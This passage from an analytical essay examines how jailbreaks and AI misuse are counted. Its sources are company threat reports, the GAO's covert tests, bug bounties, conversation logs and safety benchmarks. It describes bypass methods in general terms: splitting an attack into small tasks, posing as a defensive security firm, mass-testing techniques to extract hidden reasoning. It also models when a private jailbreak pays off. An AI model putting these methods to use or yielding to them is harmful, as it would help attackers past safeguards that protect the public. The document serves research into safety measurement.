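The distillation section contains better evidence of automated search. Claude normally shows only a summary of its reasoning, and several Chinese AI companies wanted the full text to train their own models. According to Anthropic, one of them sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, to see which would get Claude to reveal its full reasoning. Claude rejected the vast majority, and the company then used the successful techniques in a much larger operation. This fits the definition of a jailbreak only loosely, because the company was trying to extract reasoning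 rather than forbidden help. But it shows a well-funded organisation testing methods in bulk on a hosted model, without any of them appearing on a forum.

### What other companies count

OpenAI organizes its case studies by network or operation, which can be one person or hundreds. Its June 2025 report has ten case studies, and *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) has eight. Judging by their titles, ten of these 18 are at least partly about influence operations. Influence operations are unlikely to make up more than half of all misuse of ChatGPT, but they leave public posts that investigators can find and use as illustrations, which makes them easier to write up than a private conversation about malware.

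The later reports are narrower. The July 2026 report covers a single scam network in Cambodia, and the October report covers only the Russian and Iranian influence operations. OpenAI had mostly changed the format, so the drop in cases per report is not evidence of a sharp fall in misuse.

The numbers in a published case can also be poorly supported. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI reveals how criminals used ChatGPT to run scams* (2026), OpenAI said the Cambodian network may have interacted with hundreds of targets, but it based this on the scammers' own messages and couldn't verify their claims about victims' losses.

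Google's reports group evidence by what attackers do. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers the last quarter of 2025 and reports that attackers increasingly used AI for reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development. Google gives no rate for this finding, so it could reflect more misuse, more users or closer monitoring. The group also says it looks for early indicators and proofs of concept, so its selection, like Anthropic's, favours what is new.

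Microsoft's fullest account of AI misuse is its lawsuit against Storm-2139, which leaves out the prompts. In July 2026, Microsoft also reported on hackers who tampered with hotel Wi-Fi to deliver malware. Anthropic says a Russian espionage group it reported on used the same method. Microsoft described the theft and the malware, while Anthropic could see how the group used Claude. A researcher who added up the two companies' cases would count this activity twice.

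Readers can't turn any of these cases into a rate because the case studies don't include a denominator, such as the number of accounts the company reviewed or banned for the same kind of misuse in the same period. Anthropic's 30-day biology search comes closest, because the company at least reported the period and group of users it examined.

### Whether outsiders can check

The complaint that nobody can verify these reports became prominent in November 2025, when Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. It said the group got past the safeguards by breaking the attack into small tasks and telling Claude that it worked for a security firm doing defensive tests.

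Security researchers objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces, such as web domains and file signatures, that let others look for the same attackers. The researcher Kevin Beaumont took their absence as a sign that the operation would have looked unremarkable to existing defences. Others called the report marketing. Anthropic also had to correct its claim that the attackers made thousands of requests per second. They had made thousands in total, often several per second. Outsiders could have caught this error more easily if they had been able to see the data.

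Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* reports that OpenAI hadn't yet replied when asked exactly what it does to stop malicious users, though one unanswered press question is weak evidence of secrecy.

Anthropic's September 2026 report partly addresses the complaint. It lists domains, network addresses and malware names, gives examples of the requests that companies used to extract Claude's reasoning, and includes an appendix of the "skills", or reusable instruction files, that attackers wrote for Claude. Some cases have independent support. The profiling platform in the Persian Gulf closely matches a product that the journalism network Forbidden Stories described in 2023, and the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner gave Anthropic the tip that led to the Central African case.

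These details let outsiders check that an operation existed and sometimes who ran it. They are much less useful for checking what happened inside Claude. For instance, Anthropic says that a post by the Russian state outlet Sputnik Africa exactly matched text written by Claude. Outsiders can read the post but can't compare it with the conversation, which only Anthropic has. They can't check any of the report's statements about refusals either, including the "nine out of ten" figure.

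Technical indicators also can't show whether the selection was fair, because the unpublished cases might be quite different even if every published one were accurate. To judge that, an outside reviewer would need to see a random sample of all the cases Anthropic investigated, including those it didn't publish.

### Grading jailbreaks by severity

Companies already have a way to make influence operation cases more comparable. Anthropic uses the six-category Breakout Scale, which measures how far content spreads. It rated eight of its nine influence cases, and only one, the Central African radio operation, reached Category Four. Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* reports that OpenAI also uses a six-point scale and gave the Russian operation in its October 2026 report a 5, the highest rating it has given so far.

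There is no agreed equivalent for jailbreaks. In a 2026 post about the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic proposed one for cybersecurity, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Assessors score a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools they already have?
- How many different targets or tasks does it work on?
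- How little effort does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- How easily can an attacker get hold of it?

The sum of the four scores determines a provisional level. Assessors can raise the level if they think the sum understates the danger, but they can't lower it. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new gets CJS-0 regardless of its other scores.

A jailbreak's score can depend on when it is assessed. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If no other tool could find the flaw when the jailbreak was assessed, the jailbreak would be severe. Today it would score zero, because every security scanner detects the flaw. Two companies could therefore compare scores only if they assessed the jailbreaks at about the same time or stated which tools they used as a baseline.

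A shared scale would make some comparisons possible. A provider could tell a government that it had found two CJS-3 jailbreaks in a quarter, and the government would know roughly how serious they were without seeing either prompt. The levels aren't suitable for averaging, because Anthropic intends each to be several times more serious than the one below. If each were five times more serious, one CJS-4 jailbreak would be as serious as 125 at CJS-1.

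The scale doesn't measure how often people use a jailbreak, so it wouldn't help estimate the share of each attack route. It could even add to the bias, because a public jailbreak gets the full score on the fourth question, while one that takes months of specialist work to find can get zero. This makes sense for deciding what to fix first, since more people can use a public method. But if providers published only their highest-scoring jailbreaks, public methods would be over-represented, and a private one that a single criminal group used every day might be left out.

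The September 2026 report doesn't give severity levels for the jailbreaks in its cases. The proposal is an early draft and covers only cybersecurity. In the report's cybersecurity section, Anthropic doesn't describe any way of getting past refusals.

### What the law requires

Threat reports are voluntary. The EU, California and New York have passed laws that require AI companies to report certain incidents, but the trigger is usually serious harm, and a jailbreak alone isn't enough.

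The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. These are incidents that lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models comes closest to asking for jailbreak methods, because companies that sign it agree to include in their reports an analysis of the cause, covering the inputs people used and any way they got round the safeguards. Officials have a duty to keep that information confidential.

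California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include harm from catastrophic misuse of a model and theft of model weights that leads to injury. The company must give the date, explain why the incident qualifies and describe it in a short, plain statement. It doesn't have to include the prompt. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office will publish only anonymised summaries.

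New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours. It also has companies send a similar short statement to the state, not the public.

Few of the cases in Anthropic's report would clearly trigger these duties. The rocket test in Yemen apparently failed, and Anthropic mentions no injuries, so California's law probably wouldn't cover it. The French-speaking hacktivist took about 140,000 records from a European campaign platform, some of which revealed people's political opinions. The theft might count as a breach of fundamental rights under the EU's definition, if regulators accepted that Claude's help had led to it. Anthropic would then have to tell the AI Office about the incident, but it could still keep the method out of its public report.

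## Commissioned tests and bug bounties

Threat reports and incident laws depend on somebody noticing misuse, but a sponsor who pays people to attack a model doesn't have to wait for that. The testers have no reason to hide their methods from the sponsor, who can record every attempt, including the failures that rarely appear on forums or in threat reports.

When a test is carefully recorded, every route the testers try has a visibility close to 100% in the visibility formula. This removes the distortion from unequal visibility, but the shares then describe only the testers' attempts. If a sponsor assigns ten people to automated search and two to copied prompts, automated search will dominate the results, however few people use it elsewhere. A test can therefore show how often a route works under the test's rules, but not how many people use it outside the test.

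A record of failures also makes it possible to calculate a success rate. In May 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body, published tests in which researchers asked four anonymised chatbots harmful questions with and without basic jailbreak techniques. With the techniques, the chatbots complied in 90% to 100% of cases when the researchers repeated the same attack five times, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* (2024). If one success in five was enough to count, a single attempt might have worked only about 37% of the time, since 1 − 0.63⁵ ≈ 0.90. The institute chose both the questions and the attacks, so the figures don't show how often ordinary users succeeded at the time, and those models are now long out of date.

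### The GAO tests

In spring 2026, GAO tested current models without telling the companies. According to GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), the agency picked the four most used platforms as of April, which were Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. It randomly assigned two to a bombing scenario and two to an attack on the electrical grid, and identified them only by letter in the results. The report is dated 16 October, and GAO released it on 18 November.

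Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026) reports that the investigators posed as ordinary users, so no company could prepare its safeguards for the test. They tested Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026). On every platform, the prompts triggered safeguards such as refusals, deleted answers or a suspended account, and the investigators then got past them in under 12 hours using what GAO calls "common safeguard-bypassing techniques".

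ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that GAO's investigators ran the experiment only once per platform. If each test had had only a 47% chance of success, all four would still have succeeded about one time in 20. MeriTalk reports that GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance and that the results don't support comparisons between platforms. One success per platform is still enough to support the main finding, that the safeguards can fail.

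Counting prompts gives a much lower success rate than counting tests. In FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), GAO's Kevin Walsh says one company sorted more than 300 of the agency's prompts and found that about a third had received harmless answers, a third refusals, and a third redirections to something safer. The company was probably OpenAI, which reviewed 325 responses and said three fell short of its policies.

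Three in 325 is just under 1%. If every prompt had an independent 1% chance of getting such an answer, someone who sent 300 would get at least one about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). A safeguard can therefore stop nearly every prompt and still fail against a user who keeps trying. However, OpenAI graded its own model, and GAO's investigators judged the overall result more harshly.

IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI later replayed the same requests on GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, which generally refused more and offered safer alternatives. GAO didn't verify this. Replaying the same requests is also an easier test than the original, because an investigator can change the next prompt after a refusal.

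GAO withheld its prompts to keep others from reusing them. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026) reports that Anthropic told GAO it couldn't verify the findings and asked for enough detail to reproduce them. ABC News reports that GAO shared its findings with the companies on request. Everyone else has to rely on GAO's general description of its techniques.

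### If common methods are enough

The GAO result supports a more hopeful view of public data. Attackers have reasons to hide their methods, but they first have to find or buy a method worth hiding, and a rational attacker uses the working method that takes the least effort and money. If well-known techniques get people past the safeguards within a day, most attackers don't need secret ones, and public collections may resemble real use better than the visibility formula implies.

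The argument depends on costs. Let c be the cost of one attempt, q the chance that it works, r the chance that it leads to a ban, and L what a ban costs the attacker. An attacker who keeps trying needs 1 ÷ q attempts on average, so:

average cost per success = (c + rL) ÷ q

A private method is worth developing when the saving per success, multiplied by the number of successes the attacker wants, exceeds the cost of developing it.

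Suppose, using invented numbers, that each attempt takes $2 worth of time. A common technique works one time in ten, while a private method works one time in two but costs $800 to develop. Where attempts risk a ban, losing the account costs $100, and each attempt has a 5% chance of a ban with the common technique and a 1% chance with the private one.

| Situation | Cost per success, common technique | Cost per success, private method | Successes needed to recover the $800 |
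|---|---|---|---|
| No risk of a ban | $20 | $4 | 50 |
| Some risk of a ban | $70 | $6 | 13 |
| Some risk of a ban, and the common technique works only one time in 100 | $700 | $6 | 2 |

In all three situations, the common technique is the better choice for someone who wants a single answer. A private method is worth developing for someone who wants an answer every day, and it becomes worthwhile much sooner when safeguards are strong.

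The easiest method also depends on what the attacker wants. GAO wrote that the details the platforms supplied "were not novel" and that many of the specifics are on the internet. For information like that, the easiest method may be a web search rather than a jailbreak. Anthropic objected that GAO had no comparison group working without AI. GAO answered that such a comparison would be useful but was outside the scope of its work. It still concluded that the platforms had done in hours what could have taken weeks or months. That may be right, but without a comparison group it is only an estimate.

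Attackers can also choose their model. Those who need ordinary information can use whichever platform complies first, as the operators of the chikungunya platform did with questions that Claude would refuse. Common techniques will be enough for them as long as one capable model has weak safeguards, but may not be enough for someone who needs an ability that only one well-defended model has.

Common techniques can also stop working, as most posted prompts did after ChatGPT's November 2023 update. In June 2026, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks one newly reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to the company's own *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Providers seem most likely to react this fast on their most capable models, so private methods should be worth the most there.

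The GAO investigators had little reason to worry about bans. IBTimes UK reports that one company suspended an investigator's account, but only after testing had ended. Two other companies removed parts of the chat histories, and the investigators couldn't tell whether safeguards or errors were responsible. A provider's slower reviews have hardly any time to work during a test of less than 12 hours, compared with months of daily use.

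The accounts may also have been less likely than most to be blocked. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said that its moderation policies vary and that the paid US accounts GAO used have a lower risk profile than free or foreign ones. An attacker abroad might therefore face stricter checks. But an attacker loses very little from a ban if the reseller replaces blocked accounts for free.

So the argument is probably right about people who want a forbidden answer once or twice and don't need a particular model to get it, and these people may well carry out most jailbreaks. It is much weaker for people who break the same rule every day on a well-defended model. They are probably few, but they could cause much of the harm, and their methods are the ones that public collections are most likely to miss.

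Even for occasional users, the argument is about techniques, not the specific prompts in forum collections. GAO described its techniques but not its prompts, so outsiders can't tell whether the investigators pasted in posted prompts or wrote their own using familiar ideas. If most attackers write their own, a forum collection could represent the techniques in use well and still contain few of the actual prompts.

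The tests also had little chance of finding a secret method, because the investigators started with common techniques, which they presumably knew from public sources, and stopped once those worked. Their success shows that public techniques were sufficient on those platforms, but not whether other people were using something else.

### What bounties and competitions reward

A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting working attacks. It can bring in methods unknown to the sponsor, but its rules determine which methods it brings in. Anthropic has run several programmes with HackerOne, a company that manages bug bounties. The table compares three of them, using HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) and Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026).

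| | Public challenge | Bounty of May 2025 | Bounty under the terms of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | 339 participants | Experienced testers, by invitation | Applicants whom Anthropic accepts |
| What earned money | Passing all eight levels | Universal jailbreaks on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | New universal jailbreaks on a set list of biology questions |
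| Highest advertised reward | $20,000 | $25,000 | $35,000 |
| Time limit | Prizes for the first to finish | Ended on 18 May 2025 | None |

The participants in the public challenge had more than 300,000 chats with the model, or roughly 900 each. Four teams won prizes. One passed every level with a universal jailbreak, one with a borderline universal jailbreak, and two with several separate jailbreaks.

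Four of the 339 participants won prizes, which suggests that the safeguards were hard to beat and that common techniques were not enough for most participants. But winning required passing all eight levels, and a real attacker may need only one answer, so the result doesn't show that about 99% of attackers fail.

HackerOne's figures also show how prizes can affect effort. The rules offered $10,000 to the first participant to pass all levels with different jailbreaks and $20,000 to the first to do it with a single one, so anyone who thought others were ahead had a reason to give up early. Anthropic paid out $55,000, nearly twice the $30,000 offered, but participants couldn't have counted on that.

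The invitation-only programmes draw on a narrower pool of testers. Some testers in Anthropic's May 2025 bounty had also attacked an earlier version the year before. Experienced testers are well suited to finding out whether anyone can break a safeguard, but they poorly represent the typical user, who may try one prompt from Reddit and give up.

The current bounty also pays only for new jailbreaks, so a prompt that thousands of people have copied earns its finder nothing, however much harm it does. Anthropic does want reports of universal jailbreaks that are already public, and one stated aim of the programme is to give people a single legitimate channel for reporting them. But a list of paid reports would contain hardly any copied prompts and no jailbreaks that work for only one kind of request.

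People can be persuaded by a large reward to give up methods they would otherwise keep, but only if those methods qualify. The invented fraudster from earlier had a secret method worth $10 a day for 100 days. Reporting it would cost about $1,000 in lost use, far less than $35,000. But a method that gets help with fraud doesn't get answers to the set biology questions, so the programme would pay nothing for it. A criminal also has obvious reasons not to apply to an AI company and sign a contract with it.

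Anthropic gives participants in the current programme free access to a version of its latest model for authorised testing, so unlike attackers, they don't risk their own accounts or pay for failed attempts. This encourages long, expensive searches that an ordinary user would abandon. In the cost formula, c is lower and rL is close to zero, so the cheapest method for a bounty hunter may be quite different from the cheapest for a criminal.

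Most of what participants find stays private. They must sign a non-disclosure agreement and may tell the public only that the programme exists and that they belong to it. Without Anthropic's consent, they can't reveal a jailbreak, even after the company has fixed it, or describe the test questions, the classifiers or the model. Anthropic may publish whatever they submit. Some of this material has become public, including some of the 28 jailbreaks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, but outsiders see only what Anthropic chooses to release.

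Government exercises can have the same problem. According to The Decoder, about 40 researchers found 139 new ways past safeguards in a two-day US exercise in October 2024. That is about 3.5 per person, which would be a useful measure of how easily experts find new methods, but the results are not public, so readers cannot check how different the 139 were.

### The tests of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Before the launch, it said that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and outside organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking the model and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, and that none had found a universal jailbreak (Quartz, 2026).

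If testers spent a total of 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, the true rate could still be as high as one per 1,000 hours, at 95% confidence. At that rate, attackers who spent 100,000 hours on the model could find up to 100, though many might be the same one. Most attackers are probably less productive than the testers, so the real number should be lower, but a few thousand hours of testing can't rule out rare discoveries once millions of people have access.

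The US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 three days after its release. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time, and restored it on 1 July. Anthropic says that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work.

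The Amazon report doesn't contradict the pre-launch results, because the technique was narrow and the earlier claim concerned universal jailbreaks. But readers who don't know the difference can easily mistake "no universal jailbreak" for "no jailbreak". Anthropic expected testers to find many minor jailbreaks.

On 30 June Anthropic also announced a HackerOne programme where security researchers can submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. It launched the programme before users had the model back, so the announcement contains no results. The cybersecurity classifiers cover activities such as writing malware and breaking into systems. Anthropic treats fraud, game cheating and theft from cryptocurrency wallets as outside their scope, although other classifiers may block some of these. Even a complete list of valid submissions would therefore reveal little about scammers' use of the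 model.

Another bounty programme, 0DIN, reports a higher count, claiming in *One jailbreak made headlines* that it already had 11 Fable 5 jailbreaks on file before the public one. 0DIN tests each new model against every method that has worked before and counts those that still do. If the claim is true, some old methods worked even on a model with unusually strong safeguards, which is evidence for the "cheapest method that works" argument. But 0DIN benefits when people worry about jailbreaks, and its approach favours methods that somebody had already reported.

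The reports of eleven jailbreaks and of no universal jailbreaks could both be correct if 0DIN's jailbreaks were narrow. People can also disagree about whether a single case counts as a jailbreak. After a researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic said that the model hadn't produced some of the outputs and that the others contained only general information from public sources, according to Kovacs, an editor at SecurityWeek. Under the definition in *SoK*, an answer containing only public information could still count as a successful jailbreak if the model would normally have refused the request. Anthropic applied a stricter standard by asking whether the answer would help anyone do real harm.

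By September, Anthropic was describing its results in terms of severity, and it reported that it had found no evidence of a critical severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, the next version. Critical is the top level of its proposed scale, so the statement would be true even if researchers had reported dozens of serious jailbreaks one level down. It would also be true if nobody had submitted anything. To interpret it, readers would need to know how many people tried, for how long, and how many valid reports they made at each level. Anthropic could publish those totals without revealing any prompts, much as HackerOne did for the public challenge.

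## How conversation logs and benchmarks pass the bias on

Conversation logs record what people type for their own reasons, including failed jailbreak attempts, so they look like a better guide to ordinary use than commissioned exercises, where testers attack a model for pay or a prize. Researchers have released two large logs. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations from a free website where people could talk to one model or compare two side by side. WildChat comes from the free ChatGPT service that Zhao and colleagues ran.

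| | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Period | April to August 2023 | April 2023 to the end of April 2024 |
| Conversations | 1,000,000 | 1,039,785 |
| Different internet addresses | 210,479 | 204,736 |
| Models | 25, with 49% of conversations on Vicuna-13B, an open model | GPT-3.5 (76%) and GPT-4 (24%) |
| Consent to publication | In the website's terms of use | On two screens, the second only about publication |
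| Personal information | Researchers tried to delete conversations containing it | Software stripped it from the text |

Both services were free and didn't ask users to register. Zheng and colleagues believe most of their users were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. Zhao and colleagues think theirs came largely from the IT community, plus visitors from subreddits where people had shared the link.

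*How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) analysed the 777,453 English conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, which it describes as evaluation sessions, and found that adversarial and explicit prompts tend to come early. People testing a chatbot have no reason to build up slowly, unlike many people hiding a harmful purpose.

An attacker with a valuable private jailbreak had good reason to avoid both services, because the transcript could end up in a public dataset. Sellers of stolen access offer similar models without publishing anything. Careless attackers were less likely to stay away. WildChat's users clicked through two warnings and still typed large numbers of sexual requests, and many visitors to the other site probably never read its terms.

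Removing personal information may also remove some misuse. Zheng and colleagues tried to delete whole conversations that contained personal information, such as a request for a threatening message to a named person.

The logs also reveal little about whether attackers keep coming back. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* analysed the later release of WildChat, which after some cleaning held 2.5 million conversations from 1.8 million scrambled addresses, or about 1.4 per address. An attacker who returned every day for a month from a new address would look like 30 visitors. The release runs to July 2025, but because of the irregular traffic the analysis used only conversations from before September 2024, which are now more than two years old.

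### How many of the jailbreaks are on commercial models

Zheng and colleagues counted a jailbreak attempt whenever OpenAI's moderation tool, a classifier for harmful text, flagged something the user wrote, and a success whenever it flagged something the model wrote. They give figures for seven of the 25 models.

| Model | Conversations | Attempts | Attempts per 100 conversations | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
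| Vicuna-13B | 490,712 | 15,925 | 3.2 | 13,463 |
| Alpaca-13B | 62,469 | 3,043 | 4.9 | 2,112 |
| Vicuna-33B | 31,111 | 7,083 | 22.8 | 6,721 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 29,971 | 831 | 2.8 | 53 |
| GPT-3.5 | 7,578 | 175 | 2.3 | 94 |
| GPT-4 | 7,304 | 368 | 5.0 | 109 |
| Claude 2 | 2,241 | 78 | 3.5 | 18 |

GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2 account for 221 of the 22,570 successes, or about 1%. Nearly all the rest are on Vicuna and Alpaca, which had no safety training. Many of those successes aren't jailbreaks, because the model wouldn't have refused a plain request.

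Vicuna-33B attracted attempts at seven times the rate of the smaller Vicuna model. Users chose their own models on part of the site, so people who wanted explicit stories may have learned that this one wrote them well. Scripts may also have inflated the count. Zheng and colleagues found clusters of near-identical prompts, probably submitted in bulk, and their table includes duplicates. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* points out that the same classifier labelled every model's conversations, which makes comparisons between models fairer but doesn't correct for differences between their users.

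The moderation tool also limits what kinds of misuse researchers can find. The five categories that Zheng and colleagues report are sexual content, harassment, violence, hate and self-harm. None covers fraud or malware, so the tool probably wouldn't flag a polite request for a phishing email. In WildChat, 88.5% of the user messages it flagged were sexual. We can learn much more from both logs about people who want explicit writing than about criminals.

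The trends in WildChat depend partly on funding. Zhao and colleagues suspended the GPT-4 service from July to October 2023 for budget reasons, so the log contains no GPT-4 jailbreaks from those months, however common they were elsewhere.

### Mining the logs for tactics

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) used both logs to study how people try to get past safeguards when nobody has asked them to. The researchers took single-exchange conversations in which the moderation tool had flagged either the prompt or the reply. They sent each prompt to Tulu 2, a small open model with light safety training, and kept the 16,854 prompts whose answers a second classifier judged harmful.

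The researchers then read about 200 of these and defined 35 tactics. GPT-4 searched all the prompts for those tactics and for new ones. It found 105,438 uses, which software grouped into 5,688 clusters of similar tactics. Earlier work hadn't systematically documented some of these tactics, such as disguising a harmful request as humour. As with working jailbreaks on the forums, one example is enough to show that a tactic exists.

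It is less clear how much richer in tactics the logs are than the forums. The researchers also applied the method to 666 prompts from the collection by Shen and colleagues and found 510 clusters. The logs had 11 times as many clusters but also 25 times as many prompts, and a larger sample will nearly always contain more rare tactics. A fairer comparison would draw 666 prompts at random from the logs and count their clusters. Posted prompts contained slightly more tactics each, averaging 6.6 against 6.3 for logged prompts.

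The two logs may also differ a lot from each other. LMSYS-Chat-1M had 2,526 clusters, WildChat had 3,903, and the two together had 5,688. If the software grouped tactics the same way each time, only 741 clusters appeared in both (2,526 + 3,903 − 5,688), fewer than a third of those in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Each log would then be missing many tactics found in the other. But the true overlap is probably larger, because GPT-4 may have described one trick in two ways that ended up in different clusters.

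Even if some careful attackers had used these services, the filters would have removed many of their conversations. About 41% of WildChat conversations have more than one exchange, and the researchers left all of those out. Calmly worded prompts that drew calm answers would mostly be missing too, as in the study by Creo and colleagues. The Tulu 2 step may also have removed tricks that only a stronger model can follow, such as the ciphers in most of the 28 recent jailbreaks described earlier.

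### From a forum post to a training set

A posted prompt can travel a long way. Suppose somebody uploads a jailbreak to JailbreakChat and Shen and colleagues collect it. Besides folding that collection into newer datasets, other researchers have used it in several ways:

- *WildTeaming at Scale* used it to test models, and as part of the safety training data for one of the models it tested.
- Piet and colleagues used its list of forbidden questions, along with others, to complete jailbreaks that had no question attached.
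- Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, took about 10% of their 313 forbidden questions from it, and another 10% from an older benchmark called AdvBench.

Conversation logs are also used in benchmarks. Zhao and colleagues held back 14,743 conversations for a benchmark called WildBench. Anthropic reported results on WildChat itself when it released Claude 3.5, according to *SafetyPrompts*, a review by Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues of 144 open safety datasets published up to December 2024.

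The review found that 34 of the 59 datasets published in 2024 (57.6%) took some or all of their material from older ones, up from 10 of 43 (23.3%) in 2023. Röttger and colleagues interpret this as a sign of a maturing field, and reuse does make results easier to compare. But it also means that a defence can do well on several benchmarks because they share material. The review counts datasets that reuse others, not the prompts that any two have in common, so it doesn't show how large the overlap is. It also found very few datasets of natural conversations. About half of the datasets reviewed were handwritten, mostly by the researchers who published them.

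Researchers can also select opposite kinds of conversation from the same log. *WildTeaming at Scale* kept only suspected misuse from WildChat. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), which studies how ordinary conversations go wrong, removed WildChat conversations tagged as adversarial or explicit before sampling 100,000. Piet and colleagues used WildChat as their source of harmless prompts. Each choice suits its purpose, but none of the resulting datasets preserves the proportion of jailbreaks in the log.

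One experiment in *WildTeaming at Scale* suggests that a model's defences reflect its training data. The researchers trained three versions of a small model and measured how often two kinds of jailbreak succeeded against each. WildJailbreak, in the last row, is a set of 262,000 prompts and responses. The researchers built it by having AI models apply the mined tactics to harmful and harmless requests.

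| Training data | Success rate of posted prompts | Success rate of prompts built from logged tactics |
|---|---|---|
| General data with refusals removed | 66.0% | 71.0% |
| The same, plus older public safety data that included posted prompts | 27.3% | 67.7% |
| The same general data, plus WildJailbreak | 14.0% | 1.7% |

Training that included posted prompts cut the success rate of such prompts by more than half but hardly affected the success of tactics from the logs. Training on WildJailbreak helped against both, and helped most against prompts built the same way as its own. The researchers attribute the weak result on tactics from the logs to the format of the older data, which was designed for a different kind of training. That may be part of the reason, but format alone wouldn't explain why the model improved so much on posted prompts.

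WildJailbreak combines each harmful prompt with two to seven randomly chosen tactics, so a tactic's popularity among users should matter less than it would in a plain sample of the logs. But a tactic that appears in neither log still cannot be chosen.

### Using votes to simulate attackers

Piet and colleagues wanted to measure how quickly a jailbreak detector goes out of date, so they needed to know which jailbreaks people were using on each day of 2023. Providers don't release that information, so the researchers instead used users' votes on 76 JailbreakChat prompts, which they took from 188 archived copies of the site.

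Their model has two kinds of user. Novices choose popular prompts, with a probability proportional to net votes (upvotes minus downvotes). Experienced users choose trending prompts, with a probability proportional to how fast the net votes are rising. In both cases:

probability of choosing prompt i = wᵢ ÷ Σₖ wₖ

where w is the prompt's net votes for a novice and its rate of gain for an experienced user, and any negative value counts as zero. For each day, the researchers drew ten prompts, with an equal chance each time of using the novice or the experienced rule. The next table applies the rules to invented figures.

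| Prompt | Net votes | Votes gained per day | Novice's choice | Experienced user's choice | Share in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old favourite | 600 | 2 | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Fading prompt | 300 | 0 | 30% | 0% | 15% |
| New arrival | 100 | 8 | 10% | 80% | 45% |
| Private prompt | – | – | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the model, people who never visit JailbreakChat choose the same prompts as those who vote there. That is a reasonable assumption for someone who copies a famous prompt from Reddit, since the same prompts were popular in both places, but a poor one for someone who writes their own prompts or belongs to a closed group. The model's "experienced" user follows trends on a public website, which doesn't describe the people who asked others not to spread the "Anarchy" prompts.

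Votes also don't show how often people used a prompt, because someone who tried it once and someone who ran it a thousand times each had one vote. The equal split between novices and experienced users is a simplification too, and the researchers had no record of real use to check it against.

The researchers date each prompt from the day it received the most net votes and ignore its earlier votes. This leaves out the period when few people knew about the prompt and it was most like a private one.

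In tests by Piet and colleagues, a detector trained only on the first month of data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Another version, retrained every week using its own outputs as labels, caught 99.7% of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts, which was as good as retraining with human labels for everything. Piet and colleagues attribute this to jailbreaks changing slowly enough for a detector to keep up.

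The dataset's design would make jailbreaks appear to change slowly even if they didn't, though they may well be changing slowly. Each of the 76 texts appears about 40 times on average, with different harmful questions attached, so the detector was often tested on texts it had already been trained on. Vote totals also accumulate, so a prompt that was popular in spring could keep its votes, and therefore its share of the novices' choices, long after people had stopped using it.

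The researchers also tested the detector on two kinds of automated attack that weren't in the dataset. Of the attacks that got a harmful answer, it caught 10% of one kind and 14% of the other. They had left automated attacks out of the dataset because they consider such attacks rarer, more expensive and harder to carry out than copying a prompt. That may be true of most users, but a dataset without automated attacks can't confirm it.

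The dataset also doesn't show how common jailbreaks are. Jailbreaks make up about 17% of it, but the researchers found only 54 in a sample of about 19,700 WildChat prompts, or 0.3%. They checked only the 1,200 prompts that drew a toxic answer from another model, so any jailbreak that drew a harmful answer in neutral language would have stayed in the "harmless" group, where it would train the detector to let similar prompts through.

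### What gets published

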